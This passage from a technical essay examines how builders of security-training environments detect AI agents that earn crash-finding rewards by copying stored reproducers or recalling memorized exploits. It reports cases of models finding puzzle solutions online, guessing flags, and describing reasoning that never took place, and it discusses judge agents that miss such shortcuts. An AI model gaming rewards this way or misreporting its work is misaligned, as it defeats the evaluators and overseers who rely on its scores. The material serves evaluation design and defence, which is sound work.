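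The AI Cyber Challenge used a similar comparison for tasks in which a proposed code change introduced or exposed a bug. DARPA's rules counted only crashes that could not happen before the change, so a stored file that already crashed the earlier version would earn no credit, whatever its signature. The comparison also excludes previously unknown bugs the model finds in the older code, so it suits tasks about a specific change better than audits of a whole program.

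## Choosing bugs newer than the model's training data

Scrubbing doesn't help with reproducers that a model has already memorized. A builder can avoid those with a *date cut*, which admits only bugs whose reproducers first became public after the model's knowledge cutoff. In practice, neither the publication date nor the cutoff is easy to establish.

### Which date counts

A bug found by OSS-Fuzz has several dates, which can be months apart:

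| Event | What becomes public | If the builder uses this date |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz files the report | Usually nothing | Rejects some bugs that were still private at the cutoff |
| Developers commit the fix | The location of the bug, often with a description | Rejects some bugs whose reproducer appeared later |
| Developers commit a regression test | Sometimes the reproducer | Correct if the test contains the reproducer |
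| The tracker issue opens | The crash type, the stack trace and a link to the reproducer | Correct unless a test appeared first |
| A CVE entry appears, if there is one | A description and links | Admits bugs whose reproducers were already public |

Suppose a model's training cutoff is 30 April. OSS-Fuzz reports a bug on 1 March, the developers commit a fix and the crashing input on 20 March, and a CVE entry follows on 15 June. The crashing input was public for almost six weeks before the cutoff, but a builder who goes by the CVE date would count the bug as new. Dozono, Engesser and colleagues note in *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?* that a CVE record usually appears after the fix and other details are public.

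If the developers leave the bug unfixed, the issue becomes public on 30 May, after 90 days. Filtering by report date then excludes a bug whose reproducer was still private at the cutoff. Excluding a usable bug is a smaller mistake than including a leaked one, so the report date is a sensible default for OSS-Fuzz. It lets a leaked bug through only in unusual cases, such as when an old test file happens to trigger the new bug.

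Which date to use for a bug also depends on the task. If the model may look for any bug, a fix commit in its training data can reveal where to look, so the builder should use the date of the bug's first public trace. If the model is given a description of the bug, the date of the reproducer matters most.

The cutoff is also uncertain. *Harness or Model?* (2026), a comparison of coding agents on private tasks, took the latest cutoff among its models, 31 January 2026, and added a 30-day buffer. It used a fixed list of cutoffs because models can't reliably report their own. When asked repeatedly, DeepSeek's model gave three different dates between July 2023 and July 2024. The list also includes a warning about a similarly named Gemini model with a cutoff in March 2026. If the provider served that model by mistake, some tasks might not be new to it. A buffer helps when cutoff dates are vague,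 but not if a company later trains the model on newer data without changing the stated cutoff.

A company that trains its own models can search the training data for each reproducer instead of relying on dates. That should work well for a kernel reproducer written in C, and less well for a binary file that somebody posted as a hex dump. Outside suppliers of environments can't run this search, because they don't have the training data.

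Researchers can still check what is public about each bug. *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) did this for its 54 tasks and rated 32 as free of contamination risk, because the bugs were self-made or came from unpublished competition material. Another 18 had public descriptions or similar information but no matching public reproducer. For three, a reproducer existed in a different context, and for one, a public input might be similar to the answer. Checking each bug takes more work than filtering by date, but it can keep an old bug whose reproducer never became public.

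### Why a clean set expires

A bug that is newer than one model's training data may not be newer than a later model's. CyberGym's 1,507 bugs date from January 2017 to 21 April 2025. According to Wang and colleagues, 142 of them are newer than GPT-4.1's cutoff of 1 June 2024, and 88 are newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cutoff five months later. None is newer than Claude Opus 4.5's cutoff, which *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) gives as May 2025.

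Training needs far more bugs than a benchmark does. *MiMo-V2.6* cites the tens of thousands of available OSS-Fuzz bugs as a reason for choosing this task for reinforcement learning. Keeping only bugs newer than the model's training data would remove most of them. OSS-Fuzz found 13,000 vulnerabilities between 2016 and 2025, or roughly 120 a month, so a model whose training data ended six months ago would have about 700 new ones.

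Not all of these would become usable environments. Shi and colleagues started with about 2,800 OSS-Fuzz bugs and kept about 1,200 after removing those with uninformative fix messages and those they could not reproduce properly. At that rate, 700 new bugs would yield about 300 environments.

A builder could save the newest bugs for testing and for the types of crash input that a model is most likely to remember, such as short inputs and JavaScript programs. Older bugs with long binary reproducers carry less risk, although the model may still remember where the bug was.

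A date cutoff also doesn't remove stored copies of crash inputs, so builders have to check the files of new bugs as carefully as those of old ones.

### Success before and after the cutoff

If models relied heavily on recall, they should do worse on bugs disclosed after their training cutoff. Wang and colleagues tested this on CyberGym by comparing each model's results on bugs disclosed before and after its cutoff. They included the four models with more than 50 later bugs. In the table, a positive gap means the model did better on older bugs. The 95% intervals are calculated from the published counts.

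| Model | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) | −0.6 (−7.7 to 6.5) |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) | 4.1 (0.0 to 8.2) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) | −0.2 (−5.4 to 5.0) |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) | −0.4 (−3.2 to 2.4) |

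None of the differences is statistically significant. GPT-4.1 has the smallest p-values, 0.11 and 0.13 depending on the test. Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination has a limited effect, and add that the reasoning needed to reproduce these bugs is not publicly available for training. That argument is weaker for a 17-byte file, which a model could write from memory without reasoning.

The interval for GPT-4.1 shows how much the data leave open. With success rates *p*₁ = 0.0974 on *n*₁ = 1,365 older bugs and *p*₂ = 0.0563 on *n*₂ = 142 later ones, the standard error of the gap is

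√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂) = 0.0209, or 2.09 points.

The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed 4.1-point gap, runs from roughly 0 to 8.2 points. The Newcombe interval, which is better suited to small counts, runs from −1.2 to 7.3. The true gap could therefore be zero, or it could be most of GPT-4.1's 9.7% success rate on older bugs. If the observed gap came entirely from recall, recall would account for about 42% of the successes on older bugs.

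GPT-4.1's result is only weak evidence of memorization. The other three models did slightly better on later bugs, and with four comparisons, at least one gap of this size is fairly likely by chance. GPT-4.1 also did no worse on later bugs at CyberGym's level 0, where it had no description to work from and remembering a bug should help the most. It solved 5 of the 142 later bugs (3.5%), the same rate as on the whole benchmark.

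But the test would probably miss a moderate effect. Suppose recall had raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on older bugs from 8% to 12%. With 88 later bugs, a significance test would detect that difference less than a quarter of the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 650 later bugs, more than four times as many as CyberGym has for any of these models.

### Later tests with stronger models

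Shi and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models on CyberGym-E2E, where agents must find a bug without a description, write an input that triggers it, and patch it without breaking the project's tests. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on 100 Linux kernel bugs, giving agents the patch and asking for a program that crashes the unpatched kernel.

| Test | Model | Before cutoff | After cutoff | p-value (Fisher) |
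|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym-E2E | Claude Opus 4.5, $10 limit | 19.4% | 18.8% | 1.00 |
| CyberGym-E2E | Claude Opus 4.5, no cost limit | 34.2% | 34.8% | 0.89 |
| CyberGym-E2E | GPT-5.2, $10 limit | 21.7% | 13.0% | 0.19 |
| Linux kernel | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 58.6% (34 of 58) | 52.4% (22 of 42) | 0.55 |
| Linux kernel | GPT-5.1 Codex | 48.3% (28 of 58) | 45.2% (19 of 42) | 0.84 |

GPT-5.2's gap of 8.7 points is the largest in either study. The table in *CyberGym-E2E* doesn't give the group sizes, but the percentages and p-values are consistent with about 46 bugs from after the cutoff, of which GPT-5.2 solved six. If so, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −2 to 19 points. Shi and colleagues correctly describe performance before and after the cutoff as statistically indistinguishable, but that doesn't rule out a large effect.

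CyberGym-E2E is also a weak test of recall because its success rate counts any bug that the agent finds and patches. In the main experiment, Opus 4.5 succeeded on 19.2% of tasks, but its patch stopped the original reproducer in only 7.6% of tasks. In most of its successes, the agent apparently worked on a different bug from the one whose disclosure date determined the task's group. Those successes would make any benefit from recalling the original bugs harder to see.

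The kernel test is more informative in one respect, because recall should be easier than with binary files. Its bugs come from KernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers for kernel exploits and publishes many of them as source code. Yet the gaps are modest, and an identical rerun of the whole test with GPT-5.1 Codex Max changed its success rate by four points. The 95% interval for that model's gap is very wide, from about −14 to 26 points.

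Pu and colleagues also report how often a model succeeded with the first program it compiled and ran, which a model that had memorized an exploit would be expected to do. The two models did this 16 times in total, six of them on bugs from after the cutoff. These later bugs make up 42% of the set, so first-try successes were nearly as common on them as on older bugs. There is no sign in this small sample that the successes came mainly from recall.

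Pu and colleagues date each bug by its patch, which is a weakness because KernelCTF publishes exploits only after a grace period. A bug patched shortly before the cutoff counts as old even if its exploit appeared after the cutoff. Such errors make the old and new groups more alike and could hide some of the effect.

### Are later bugs harder?

A before-and-after comparison assumes that older and later bugs are equally difficult. Later bugs could be harder, because fuzzers tend to find easy ones first. They could also be easier, since new projects and newly written code may still have simple bugs. Easier later bugs could cancel out the advantage that models get from remembering older ones.

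CyberGym and the kernel study both checked whether bugs from before and after the training cutoffs differ in difficulty. CyberGym found similar reproducer lengths in the two groups. The kernel study, by Pu and colleagues, found a similar mix of memory errors and nearly equal shares of race conditions, which are harder to reproduce because they depend on the timing of concurrent operations. These results make a large difference in difficulty less likely, but the code could still be harder to understand in one group than in the other.

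Comparing two models on the same bugs would control for difficulty better. CyberGym has 54 bugs that are newer than GPT-4.1's training cutoff but older than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. If recall matters, Claude's lead over GPT-4.1 should be larger on those 54 than on the 88 bugs that are new to both models. Bug difficulty would affect both models, though not necessarily equally. A result from only 54 bugs would be imprecise, but a newer benchmark could use many more models and dates.

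GPT-4.1 and o4-mini have the same training cutoff, so Wang and colleagues compared them on the same two groups of bugs. Only GPT-4.1 did worse on the later group, which suggests that the later bugs were not harder for every model. This evidence is weak because o4-mini solved only four of the later bugs and often stopped early to ask for confirmation.

### No split for the highest-scoring models

The CyberGym splits cover models that solved at most 13% of tasks in either group. Claude Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026, and depthfirst reports that several companies now claim more than 90%. No comparable split seems to exist for these higher-scoring models. CyberGym can't provide one for any model with a cutoff after April 2025, because it has no bugs from after that date.

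Other benchmarks provide little evidence about bugs newer than the models' training data. Shi and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on an expanded set of 920 tasks, and it found and patched a bug in 65.9% of them, but they didn't report separate results for older and newer bugs. Mythos and GPT-5.5 each triggered 39 of the 41 V8 bugs in ExploitBench, but Brumley acknowledges that the benchmark has no held-out set of newer bugs. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that only three of their 40 bugs were newer than every tested model's cutoff. They chose not to calculate a success rate for those three because most of the later tasks were on Windows, so the effect of recency couldn't be separated from the effects of platform and difficulty.

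*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested newer models on six bugs linked to Mythos's public disclosures. Even when told which file to examine, GPT-5.5 found two of the bugs and Claude Opus 4.7 found one. With six bugs and no older ones for comparison, the test can't show how much recall from training data contributes to high scores elsewhere.

Results from weaker models may not carry over to stronger ones. A stronger model may have memorized more, but it also relies less on recall because it can solve more bugs by investigating. Recall could therefore matter more or less for a model that scores 85% than for one that scores 10%.

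### Code that was never public

Another way to test for contamination is to use code that no outside model could have been trained on. Dozono and colleagues compared five models on 100 vulnerabilities from open-source Java projects and 35 from Teamscale, a commercial code-analysis product. They gave each model the files that developers changed to fix each vulnerability and asked which methods (the functions in a Java class) needed fixing. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 20 points lower on the commercial code. Precision fell from 56% to 34%.

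The gap is much larger than most in the date-based tests, but it may have other causes. All 35 private vulnerabilities came from one product, whose bugs may be harder to find. The types of vulnerability also differed, with access-control problems making up 71% of the private set and 46% of the public one. A model may also do better on public code because its training data included the project, even if it didn't include the particular bug.

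Dozono and colleagues also split the open-source vulnerabilities by year. All five models had lower F1 scores on CVEs from 2023 onwards, but only o3-mini's drop, from 0.70 to 0.44, was significant. The models' training cutoffs range from October 2023 to October 2024, and 18 of the 19 later CVEs date from 2023. Many of them could therefore have been in the training data, so the split is not a clean test of the cutoff.

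The study provides little evidence about crash inputs because naming a faulty method is mainly recognition. A model gets credit if one of the methods it names is among those the developers changed. To earn a crash reward, it has to write an input that passes the program's earlier checks and triggers the bug. Remembering something about a bug may help a lot with detecting it but very little with triggering it, as with the BountyBench agents that named the right CVE but rarely succeeded. A similar comparison for crash rewards would need private C or C++ programs with known bugs and working harnesses.

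### Newer public bugs

Vals AI's CyberBench uses the same kind of OSS-Fuzz bugs as CyberGym, but only those collected after CyberGym's original window. In November 2026, Vals AI ranked a model listed as Wonder first, with an overall score of 80.36% across the crash-input and patching tracks.

A bug can be newer than CyberGym and still older than a model's cutoff, so this score doesn't show that current models do well without recall. *Harness or Model?* gives Claude Opus 4.8's cutoff as January 2026, so the model could have seen reproducers published in the second half of 2025. Separate results for each track and each model's cutoff would make CyberBench more useful for measuring recall, but with only 60 crash-input tasks, some of the groups would be very small.

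The supply of newer bugs is growing, partly because AI models now find many of them. The research group Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organizations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and 262% in May. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* already includes bugs that its developers found with their own AI tools. These bugs have public reports, so they avoid leakage only for models whose training data is older than the reports.

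### Unpublished bugs

The safest way to rule out a public reproducer is to use an unpublished bug. Brumley describes a system that searches open-source software for unknown bugs and turns each crashing input it finds into a training environment. This reduces the chance that the model has memorized the bug or its exploit. He reports supplying some partner companies with up to 10,000 environments a month.

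Brumley has a commercial interest in this approach because he supplies the environments he is promoting. At ten thousand new bugs a month, the system would take less than six weeks to match the 13,000 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz found in about nine years. The number may be so high because the system searches many more projects than OSS-Fuzz, or because several environments share a bug. If environments share bugs, a model could memorize the answer in one and use it in another, so the number of distinct bugs matters more than the number of environments.

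Builders who use unpublished bugs also have a duty to report them to the maintainers, since attackers may find the same flaws. Wang and colleagues reported the 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities they found, and planned to wait for a patch or 90 days before publishing them. Delaying a report to keep an environment clean for longer has little benefit. Once a company has collected a model's training data, that model can't memorize a later bug report, so reporting the bug mainly makes the environment less useful for future models.

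Sharing the environments is riskier. Each one identifies a program with an unpatched vulnerability, and the grader's files may include an input that triggers it. If a builder sells the environment before the maintainers fix the bug, more people have access to a working attack. Waiting for the fix reduces that risk, and the environment remains uncontaminated for a model whose training data is older than the bug report.

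Finding and confirming the bugs is expensive. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 1,748 programs from 431 projects. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, from which the researchers manually confirmed 7 unique new vulnerabilities. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, from which they confirmed 22, including four that GPT-4.1 also found. A GPT-4.1 attempt cost roughly $2 per program in their main experiments. At that rate, its search would have cost about $3,500, or $500 per confirmed bug, excluding human labour. Current models are much better at finding bugs, so the cost per bug may now be far lower.

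The cost of human review may be harder to reduce. According to Brumley, security experts still have to build the grader, check transcripts for memorization and reward hacking, and decide what to do when a model finds a valid bug that the builder didn't know about. Injecting bugs, as CyberForge does, removes the need to find and report new vulnerabilities, but the injected bugs may be less realistic.

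## Detecting copied and recalled inputs

Some leaked inputs will get past scrubbing and date cuts, so a builder also needs ways to check what models submit. The simplest checks need only the submitted file. A builder can also use a record of the agent's actions to trace where the file came from, or test for recall directly by changing the task and running it again.

### Comparing a submission with known reproducers

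A builder can compute a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of a file's exact contents) for every submission and compare it with the hashes of known reproducers. This is fast and rarely gives a false alarm on a long file, but it misses a copy if even one byte has been changed.

*Edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one file into another, can detect copies with small changes. It is slow to compute on large files, so a builder with thousands of reproducers might first narrow the search with similarity hashes, which give similar files similar fingerprints. A 17-byte file contains too little data for these hashes to be much use.

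A model can also hide a copied file inside a longer one. The builder can remove the added material by minimizing the submission, deleting pieces for as long as the program still crashes in the same place. However, minimizing also makes independent answers look alike, because it removes most of what their authors were free to choose. If two people discovered the GraphicsMagick bug separately, their minimized files would probably both be about 17 bytes long and nearly identical.

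That bug shows how misleading similarity can be. The agent's file in Wang and colleagues' example has an edit distance of one from the known reproducer, which sounds like strong evidence of copying:

| Part of the file | Agent's file and reproducer | Could the agent have chosen differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Signature (8 bytes) | Identical | No, it identifies the file as MNG |
| Chunk length (4 bytes) | Identical, with the value 1 | Barely, since only lengths from 1 to 4 trigger the bug |
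| Chunk name, LOOP (4 bytes) | Identical | No, the bug is in the code for this chunk |
| Content (1 byte) | 00 instead of 20 | Yes, the value doesn't affect the crash |

An agent trying to make the shortest possible file will also choose a length of 1. The format and the bug then determine 16 of the 17 bytes, and the two files differ in the remaining one. Both crash files also lack the header chunk that follows the signature in the project's sample MNG file, but omitting it is an obvious thing to try in a short test file.

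The strength of the evidence depends on how likely a match would be without copying. For a byte that any working input must contain, a match is certain either way, so it is no evidence at all. If an independent agent would choose the reproducer's value for a free byte with probability *m*, a match makes copying 1/*m* times more likely relative to independent work. For *k* such bytes, the factor is

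(1/*m*)ᵏ.

If all 256 values are equally likely, four matching free bytes give a factor of about 4 billion. But agents often fill unimportant bytes with zeros. If each of those bytes is zero half the time, four matching zeros give a factor of only 16. In the GraphicsMagick example, a match on the unusual value 20 would have been more suspicious than a match on 00.

A builder can find the free bytes by changing each byte of the known reproducer in turn and running the result. Trying ten values for each of 259 bytes, the median length in CyberGym, takes 2,590 runs, or a little over two minutes at 0.05 seconds each. Changing one byte at a time can miss free bytes that have to change together, such as a chunk's content and its checksum, so this method tends to understate the evidence of copying.

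*Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar allowance for patches. A Claude-based auditor compared each patch with the reference patch and estimated the probability that it was memorized, ignoring overlap that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then recalculated the SWE-bench scores with stricter and looser limits on that probability, and Mythos Preview kept its lead at every limit. Trying many limits is sensible when nobody knows the right one, but it shows only that the ranking is robust, not how many patches the model recalled.

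A builder can also compare the rollouts in a group, even without a known reproducer. If 12 of 16 rollouts submit files with the same unusual values in their free bytes, the files probably have a common source, such as a stored file or the model's memory. Agreement on common values such as zero is much weaker evidence, because copies of the same model tend to choose the same values anyway.

### Tracing where the bytes came from

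To detect a stored copy, a builder can log the hash of every file that the agent opens, then check whether the submission matches one of those files or contains a long stretch of its free bytes. The log should come from the operating system, because a script can copy a file without any of its contents appearing in the transcript.

*ATOBench* (2026) traces data in a similar way in its study of penetration-testing agents that receive false evidence from their targets. It links each action to earlier observations through matching values or hashes, and keeps pointers to the original log lines so others can check the links. For crash inputs, the matching values might be a list of numbers in a C test and the bytes of the binary file the agent made from them.

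An agent may open a crashing file without copying it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that counts a run as misleading only if there is evidence that the environment exposed a shortcut, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. The audit doesn't count a run as misleading if the agent read a hidden file that had no influence on its submission. An agent that reads old regression tests to learn a format and then writes its own input should pass for the same reason.

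Recall is harder to trace because the model doesn't need to open a file. A builder can instead check whether the agent skipped the expected work, for example by producing a working input before opening the vulnerable code. Shao and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent was asked for an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that sorts any list of a given length. The agent submitted the best known network, a published one with 60 comparisons, and its transcript showed no search. The researchers' audit classed the full score as misleading.

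Nobody is likely to write 60 correct comparisons without searching for them or remembering them. A short crash input may require neither, because many parsers crash on simple malformed files. To find the environments where success without visible work suggests recall, the builder could submit a fixed set of generic files to every environment, such as an empty file and one with an oversized length field. If one of them crashes the program, an early success in that environment is weak evidence of recall.

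This check also misses models that read the code without using it and then submit a memorized input. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* tells the agent to derive every input from source files it has read and to cite the file and line where each crash's error occurs. A program can check these citations, but an agent that sees the sanitizer report can copy the location from the report's stack trace. The citations are more useful if the agent has to give them before its first successful submission.

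The record of the GraphicsMagick run is much more informative than the file. Before writing its first file, the agent read the code that handles the LOOP chunk and installed a tool to view the bytes of the sample MNG file.

That first file, with its empty LOOP chunk, fits the task description but doesn't trigger the bug, because the code skips empty chunks. An agent that remembered the 17-byte reproducer would have had little reason to submit a 16-byte file first. This agent might still have remembered something about the bug, but probably little beyond what the description provided.

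### Judging agents and human reviewers

Large training runs produce too many transcripts for people to read, so builders use language models to review them. *ExploitGym* gives a judging agent the full transcript, the task and every file the agent produced. The judge decides whether the agent used the intended vulnerability or took a shortcut, such as exploiting an unrelated bug or reproducing a known public exploit.

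Wang, Schiller and colleagues tested two such judges on 58 successful runs that two of the researchers had labelled by hand. Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 matched the human label every time. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 matched it on 56 runs, and both of its errors were accepting an exploit for an unrelated bug. In the main experiments, the two judges gave the same verdict on 294 of 313 runs, and people decided the rest. Only the Claude judge checked the runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

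These results don't show that the judges can recognize recall. Human reviewers labeled only whether an exploit triggered the intended bug, which can be checked by running the exploit. A remembered exploit for the right bug would have received the same label as an original one. Even for the question Wang, Schiller and colleagues tested, a perfect score on 58 runs is consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%.

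Judges can also miss cheating, and people who check only the transcripts a judge flags can find false alarms but not missed cases. In 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built a tool to review transcripts and used it on its own agent tests. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, the tool found four cases in which a model solved a puzzle by finding its solution online, three involving GPT-5 and one involving o3. People confirmed all four, but CAISI notes that the tool may have missed others.

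A builder could measure what a judge misses by creating runs in which the source of the input is known. For stored copies, it is enough to put a reproducer in the environment and tell the agent to submit a slightly altered copy. For recall, the builder could train a small model on a set of reproducers until it can write them from memory, then mix its transcripts with ones in which the agent worked out the input itself. The judge's detection rate on these runs would be a rough guide to its rate on real ones, since models that copy unprompted may leave different signs.

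Brumley thinks security experts must check transcripts for memorization. They can notice when an agent chooses a strange value that nothing it has seen would suggest. But at the scale he describes, they can read only a small sample. If each of 10,000 environments a month produces 16 rollouts and a transcript takes ten minutes to read, reading a month's transcripts would take about 27,000 hours, the work of roughly 170 full-time reviewers. Automatic checks can select transcripts for the experts, who can also read a random sample to estimate how many cases the checks miss.

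Experts and judging agents should not rely much on a model's explanation of how it found an input. The system message in *ExploitBench* tells the model that it has no prior knowledge of any vulnerability and must ignore anything it thinks it knows about a CVE. This may discourage recall, but it also discourages the model from mentioning a memory it did use. A model may also describe independent reasoning that never took place, as in the Endor Labs case.

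A wrong explanation doesn't prove recall either, because an agent can find a bug by trial and error and still explain it badly. *Beyond True or False* (2026) catalogues errors in models' explanations of vulnerabilities, such as losing track of how data moves through a program or mistaking a superficial feature for the cause.

### Asking for the input without the source

A more direct test is to ask the model for a crashing input without giving it the program, as *Reveree* did with the flags of hacking puzzles. The builder should also leave out the bug's description and name only the project, the harness and the issue number. Otherwise, a model that knows the MNG format could write a working file from CyberGym's description of the GraphicsMagick bug without remembering the reproducer.

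To score the test, the builder runs each answer on the vulnerable program and compares its free bytes with those of the known reproducer. A working answer may still be a lucky guess, so the test needs two controls:

- **Newer bugs.** The builder sends the same kind of prompt for bugs disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff, with similar formats and reproducer lengths. Successes on these show how often guessing works.
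- **Swapped issue numbers.** The builder repeats each prompt with the number of a different bug in the same project. If the model writes the same file for both, it is probably producing a generic malformed file.

Suppose the model succeeds on 12 of 100 older bugs and 5 of 100 newer ones. The difference of 7 percentage points has a 95% interval from about −1 to 15, so it could be due to chance. Detecting a true difference of this size four times out of five would take about 250 bugs in each group. Running the model several times on each bug would give a better estimate for that bug, but the comparison would still need more bugs.

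In CAISI's transcripts, all 14 models analyzed tried at least once to guess a Cybench flag without solving the puzzle, and no guess was correct. Most guesses combined words from the task, but a model that had memorized the flags should have got some right. This evidence is limited because the models are from 2025 or earlier and, as with *Reveree*, flags may be easier or harder to remember than crash inputs.

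A model that can't produce the input from an issue number may still recall it during the real task, because seeing the vulnerable function with its original names and comments could prompt the memory. The builder can test for this by leaving the source in place and changing the program.

### Changing the program so that the old input fails

The builder can make a small change that disables the known reproducer but keeps the bug. In GraphicsMagick, for example, the builder could replace the chunk name LOOP with four other letters throughout the decoder and the sample files. An agent that reads the code could still trigger the bug, but the remembered 17 bytes would no longer reach it. Reversing the order of the length and name fields would have a similar effect.

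Before using a changed program, the builder has to confirm that the old reproducer no longer crashes it and that a version translated into the new format still does. The translated version must also stop crashing the program once the builder applies the fix. Any documentation or sample files have to match the new format, or the task becomes unfair.

If the model succeeds less often on the changed program, recall is only one possible reason. The change also makes the model's legitimate knowledge of the MNG format partly wrong. Models can do worse even when a change doesn't affect how the program works. *Beyond True or False* rewrote vulnerable code without changing its behaviour and found that the models' F1 score for vulnerability reasoning fell by 26.7%. It still fell by 14.5% when the prompts included guidance on types of vulnerability.

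The builder therefore needs to make the same kind of change to programs whose bugs are newer than the model's training data. The drop there shows how much harder the change makes the task when there is nothing to recall. If *S* is the success rate, the estimated effect of recall is

(*S*(old, original) − *S*(old, changed)) − (*S*(new, original) − *S*(new, changed)).

Suppose changing the code so that the old reproducer no longer works lowers success from 60% to 40% on older bugs and from 55% to 47% on newer ones. Recall would then account for about 12 points, the difference between the 20-point and 8-point drops. A second control is to change the code just as much but leave the old reproducer working, for example by renaming variables. If success falls equally in that case, the drop comes from unfamiliar code rather than the disabled reproducer.

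Everything else should stay the same in each pair of runs. *ATOBench* is a useful template for this, although it altered the evidence shown to agents rather than the programs themselves. It compared 225 pairs of runs, 15 for each combination of five models and three target types. Both runs in a pair used the same model, prompt, tools and budget, and the study balanced the order of the two conditions.

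No published study seems to have run this test on crash inputs. The closest equivalent in security is *PATCHBENCH*, which uses altered versions of old bugs. Outside security, Anthropic found most of the questions and answers from CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts, in its training data, and wrote variants of 100 of the questions. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, Claude Mythos Preview and two competing models all scored slightly higher on the variants than on the originals. An answer can therefore be in a model's training data without raising the model's score, at least for chart questions.

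A model may also remember the old input, read the changed code and translate the input to the new format. The test would not count this as recall. That matters less for a crash reward, because the model had to understand how the program parses the file, though it may have skipped the search for the bug. Once a builder has made and checked the changed programs, it makes sense to train on them instead of the originals.

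### Do new exploits rule out memorization?

Brumley uses a different argument to show that Claude Mythos Preview didn't simply repeat known exploits in *ExploitBench*. He points to three of its V8 bugs:

| Bug | Why Brumley considers the result new |
|---|---|
| CVE-2023-6702 | The model took a very different route from the public exploit |
| CVE-2024-7965 | It succeeded on a type of processor where the team's expert doubted the bug was exploitable |
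| CVE-2024-0519 | The team knew of no public exploit |

The evidence against copying is strongest for CVE-2023-6702. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) quotes Lee, who had privately discussed the route the model took with the developer of an earlier exploit. The two had dismissed it as too complex. Lee writes that the model succeeded "without any publicly available information on this specific exploit technique". As a specialist who has worked on this bug, Lee is well placed to know what is public, and the model could not have copied an exploit that nobody had written.

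The other two examples depend more on how thoroughly the team searched. In Bugcrowd's announcement of the benchmark, Brumley concludes from CVE-2024-0519 that the model's success is "not just memorization, as there is no public exploit available". But attackers had already used this bug, so an exploit existed. It probably never reached the training data, though the team can't check that directly.

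A new route also rules out copying only for that part of the exploit. The model still had to trigger the bug, and it may have taken the trigger from elsewhere. Lee and Brumley gave every agent the patch, and they acknowledge that many patches include a test that triggers the bug. They considered removing these tests but kept the original commits. An agent may therefore have needed only to copy the test to cause the crash, which is the part that matters for a crash reward.

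Lee and Brumley's automated audit can't separate recall from original work either. It flagged 429 submissions that contained fixed memory addresses, and none of those submissions earned credit under the randomized grading. Such addresses could come from a published exploit, but Lee and Brumley's example, 0x12345678, looks more like a placeholder than an address from a write-up.

Three striking cases are weak evidence about the other 38 bugs. *ExploitBench* has no held-out set for comparison, and outsiders can't read the Mythos transcripts. Brumley says that a confidentiality agreement covers them and that they contain unpublished working exploits. That is a good reason to withhold them, but it means the argument depends on the team's own reading of them.

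Tests on newer bugs show that models can build exploits they haven't seen. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview exploited all 12 smart contracts (programs that manage funds on a blockchain) in a set of attacks reported after its knowledge cutoff. In *ExploitGym*, GPT-5.4 turned a crash reported in October 2025, after its cutoff, into a working exploit. Neither test measures recall of crash inputs, because smart contracts don't involve memory errors and the *ExploitGym* agent received the reproducer as part of the task.

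A crash input is unlikely to be a copy if it reaches the target bug through a different part of the file format from every known reproducer. The builder shouldn't give extra reward for novelty, though, because a model could earn it by rearranging a reproducer it already had.

### Acting on a positive result

When a check flags an input as copied or recalled, the builder can cancel the reward for that rollout. The share of cancellations that are mistakes depends on how common copying is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 successful rollouts are copies, and the check catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the legitimate successes. It will flag 45 copies and about 48 legitimate rollouts, so more than half of the cancelled rewards will be mistakes.

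With group relative policy optimization, a detector that wrongly flags an honest rollout trains the model against the investigation that led to the crash. If two of eight rollouts find a bug honestly, each has an advantage of +1.73. If the detector flags one of them and its reward becomes 0, its advantage falls to −0.38. Leaving the flagged rollout out of the group avoids this but does less to discourage real copying. A reasonable compromise is to give zero reward when the log shows that the agent submitted a stored file, and to leave out rollouts that are only suspicious.

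False alarms are also likely to be concentrated in particular kinds of bugs. A similarity-based detector will flag short inputs most often, because the format and the bug determine most of their bytes. A rule that rejects any file within one byte of a known reproducer would have denied the GraphicsMagick agent its reward. Over many environments, such a rule could teach a model to write needlessly long inputs.

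If several rollouts in an environment look suspicious, the problem is probably the environment. If it contains a stored copy of the crash input, the builder can delete the copy and keep using the environment. If the model remembers the input, the builder can change the program or drop the environment for that model, though a model with an earlier training cutoff may still be able to use it. Mistakenly dropping one of tens of thousands of old OSS-Fuzz bugs does little harm, but when only a few hundred environments are newer than the model's training data, it is worth having an expert review one before dropping it.

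A builder can also test for copying by leaving a working reproducer in the files of a few environments and running the model on them at regular intervals during training. If the share of runs that submit the stored file rises, training is probably rewarding copying in other environments. The builder must not train on these test runs, because that would reward the copying they are meant to detect.
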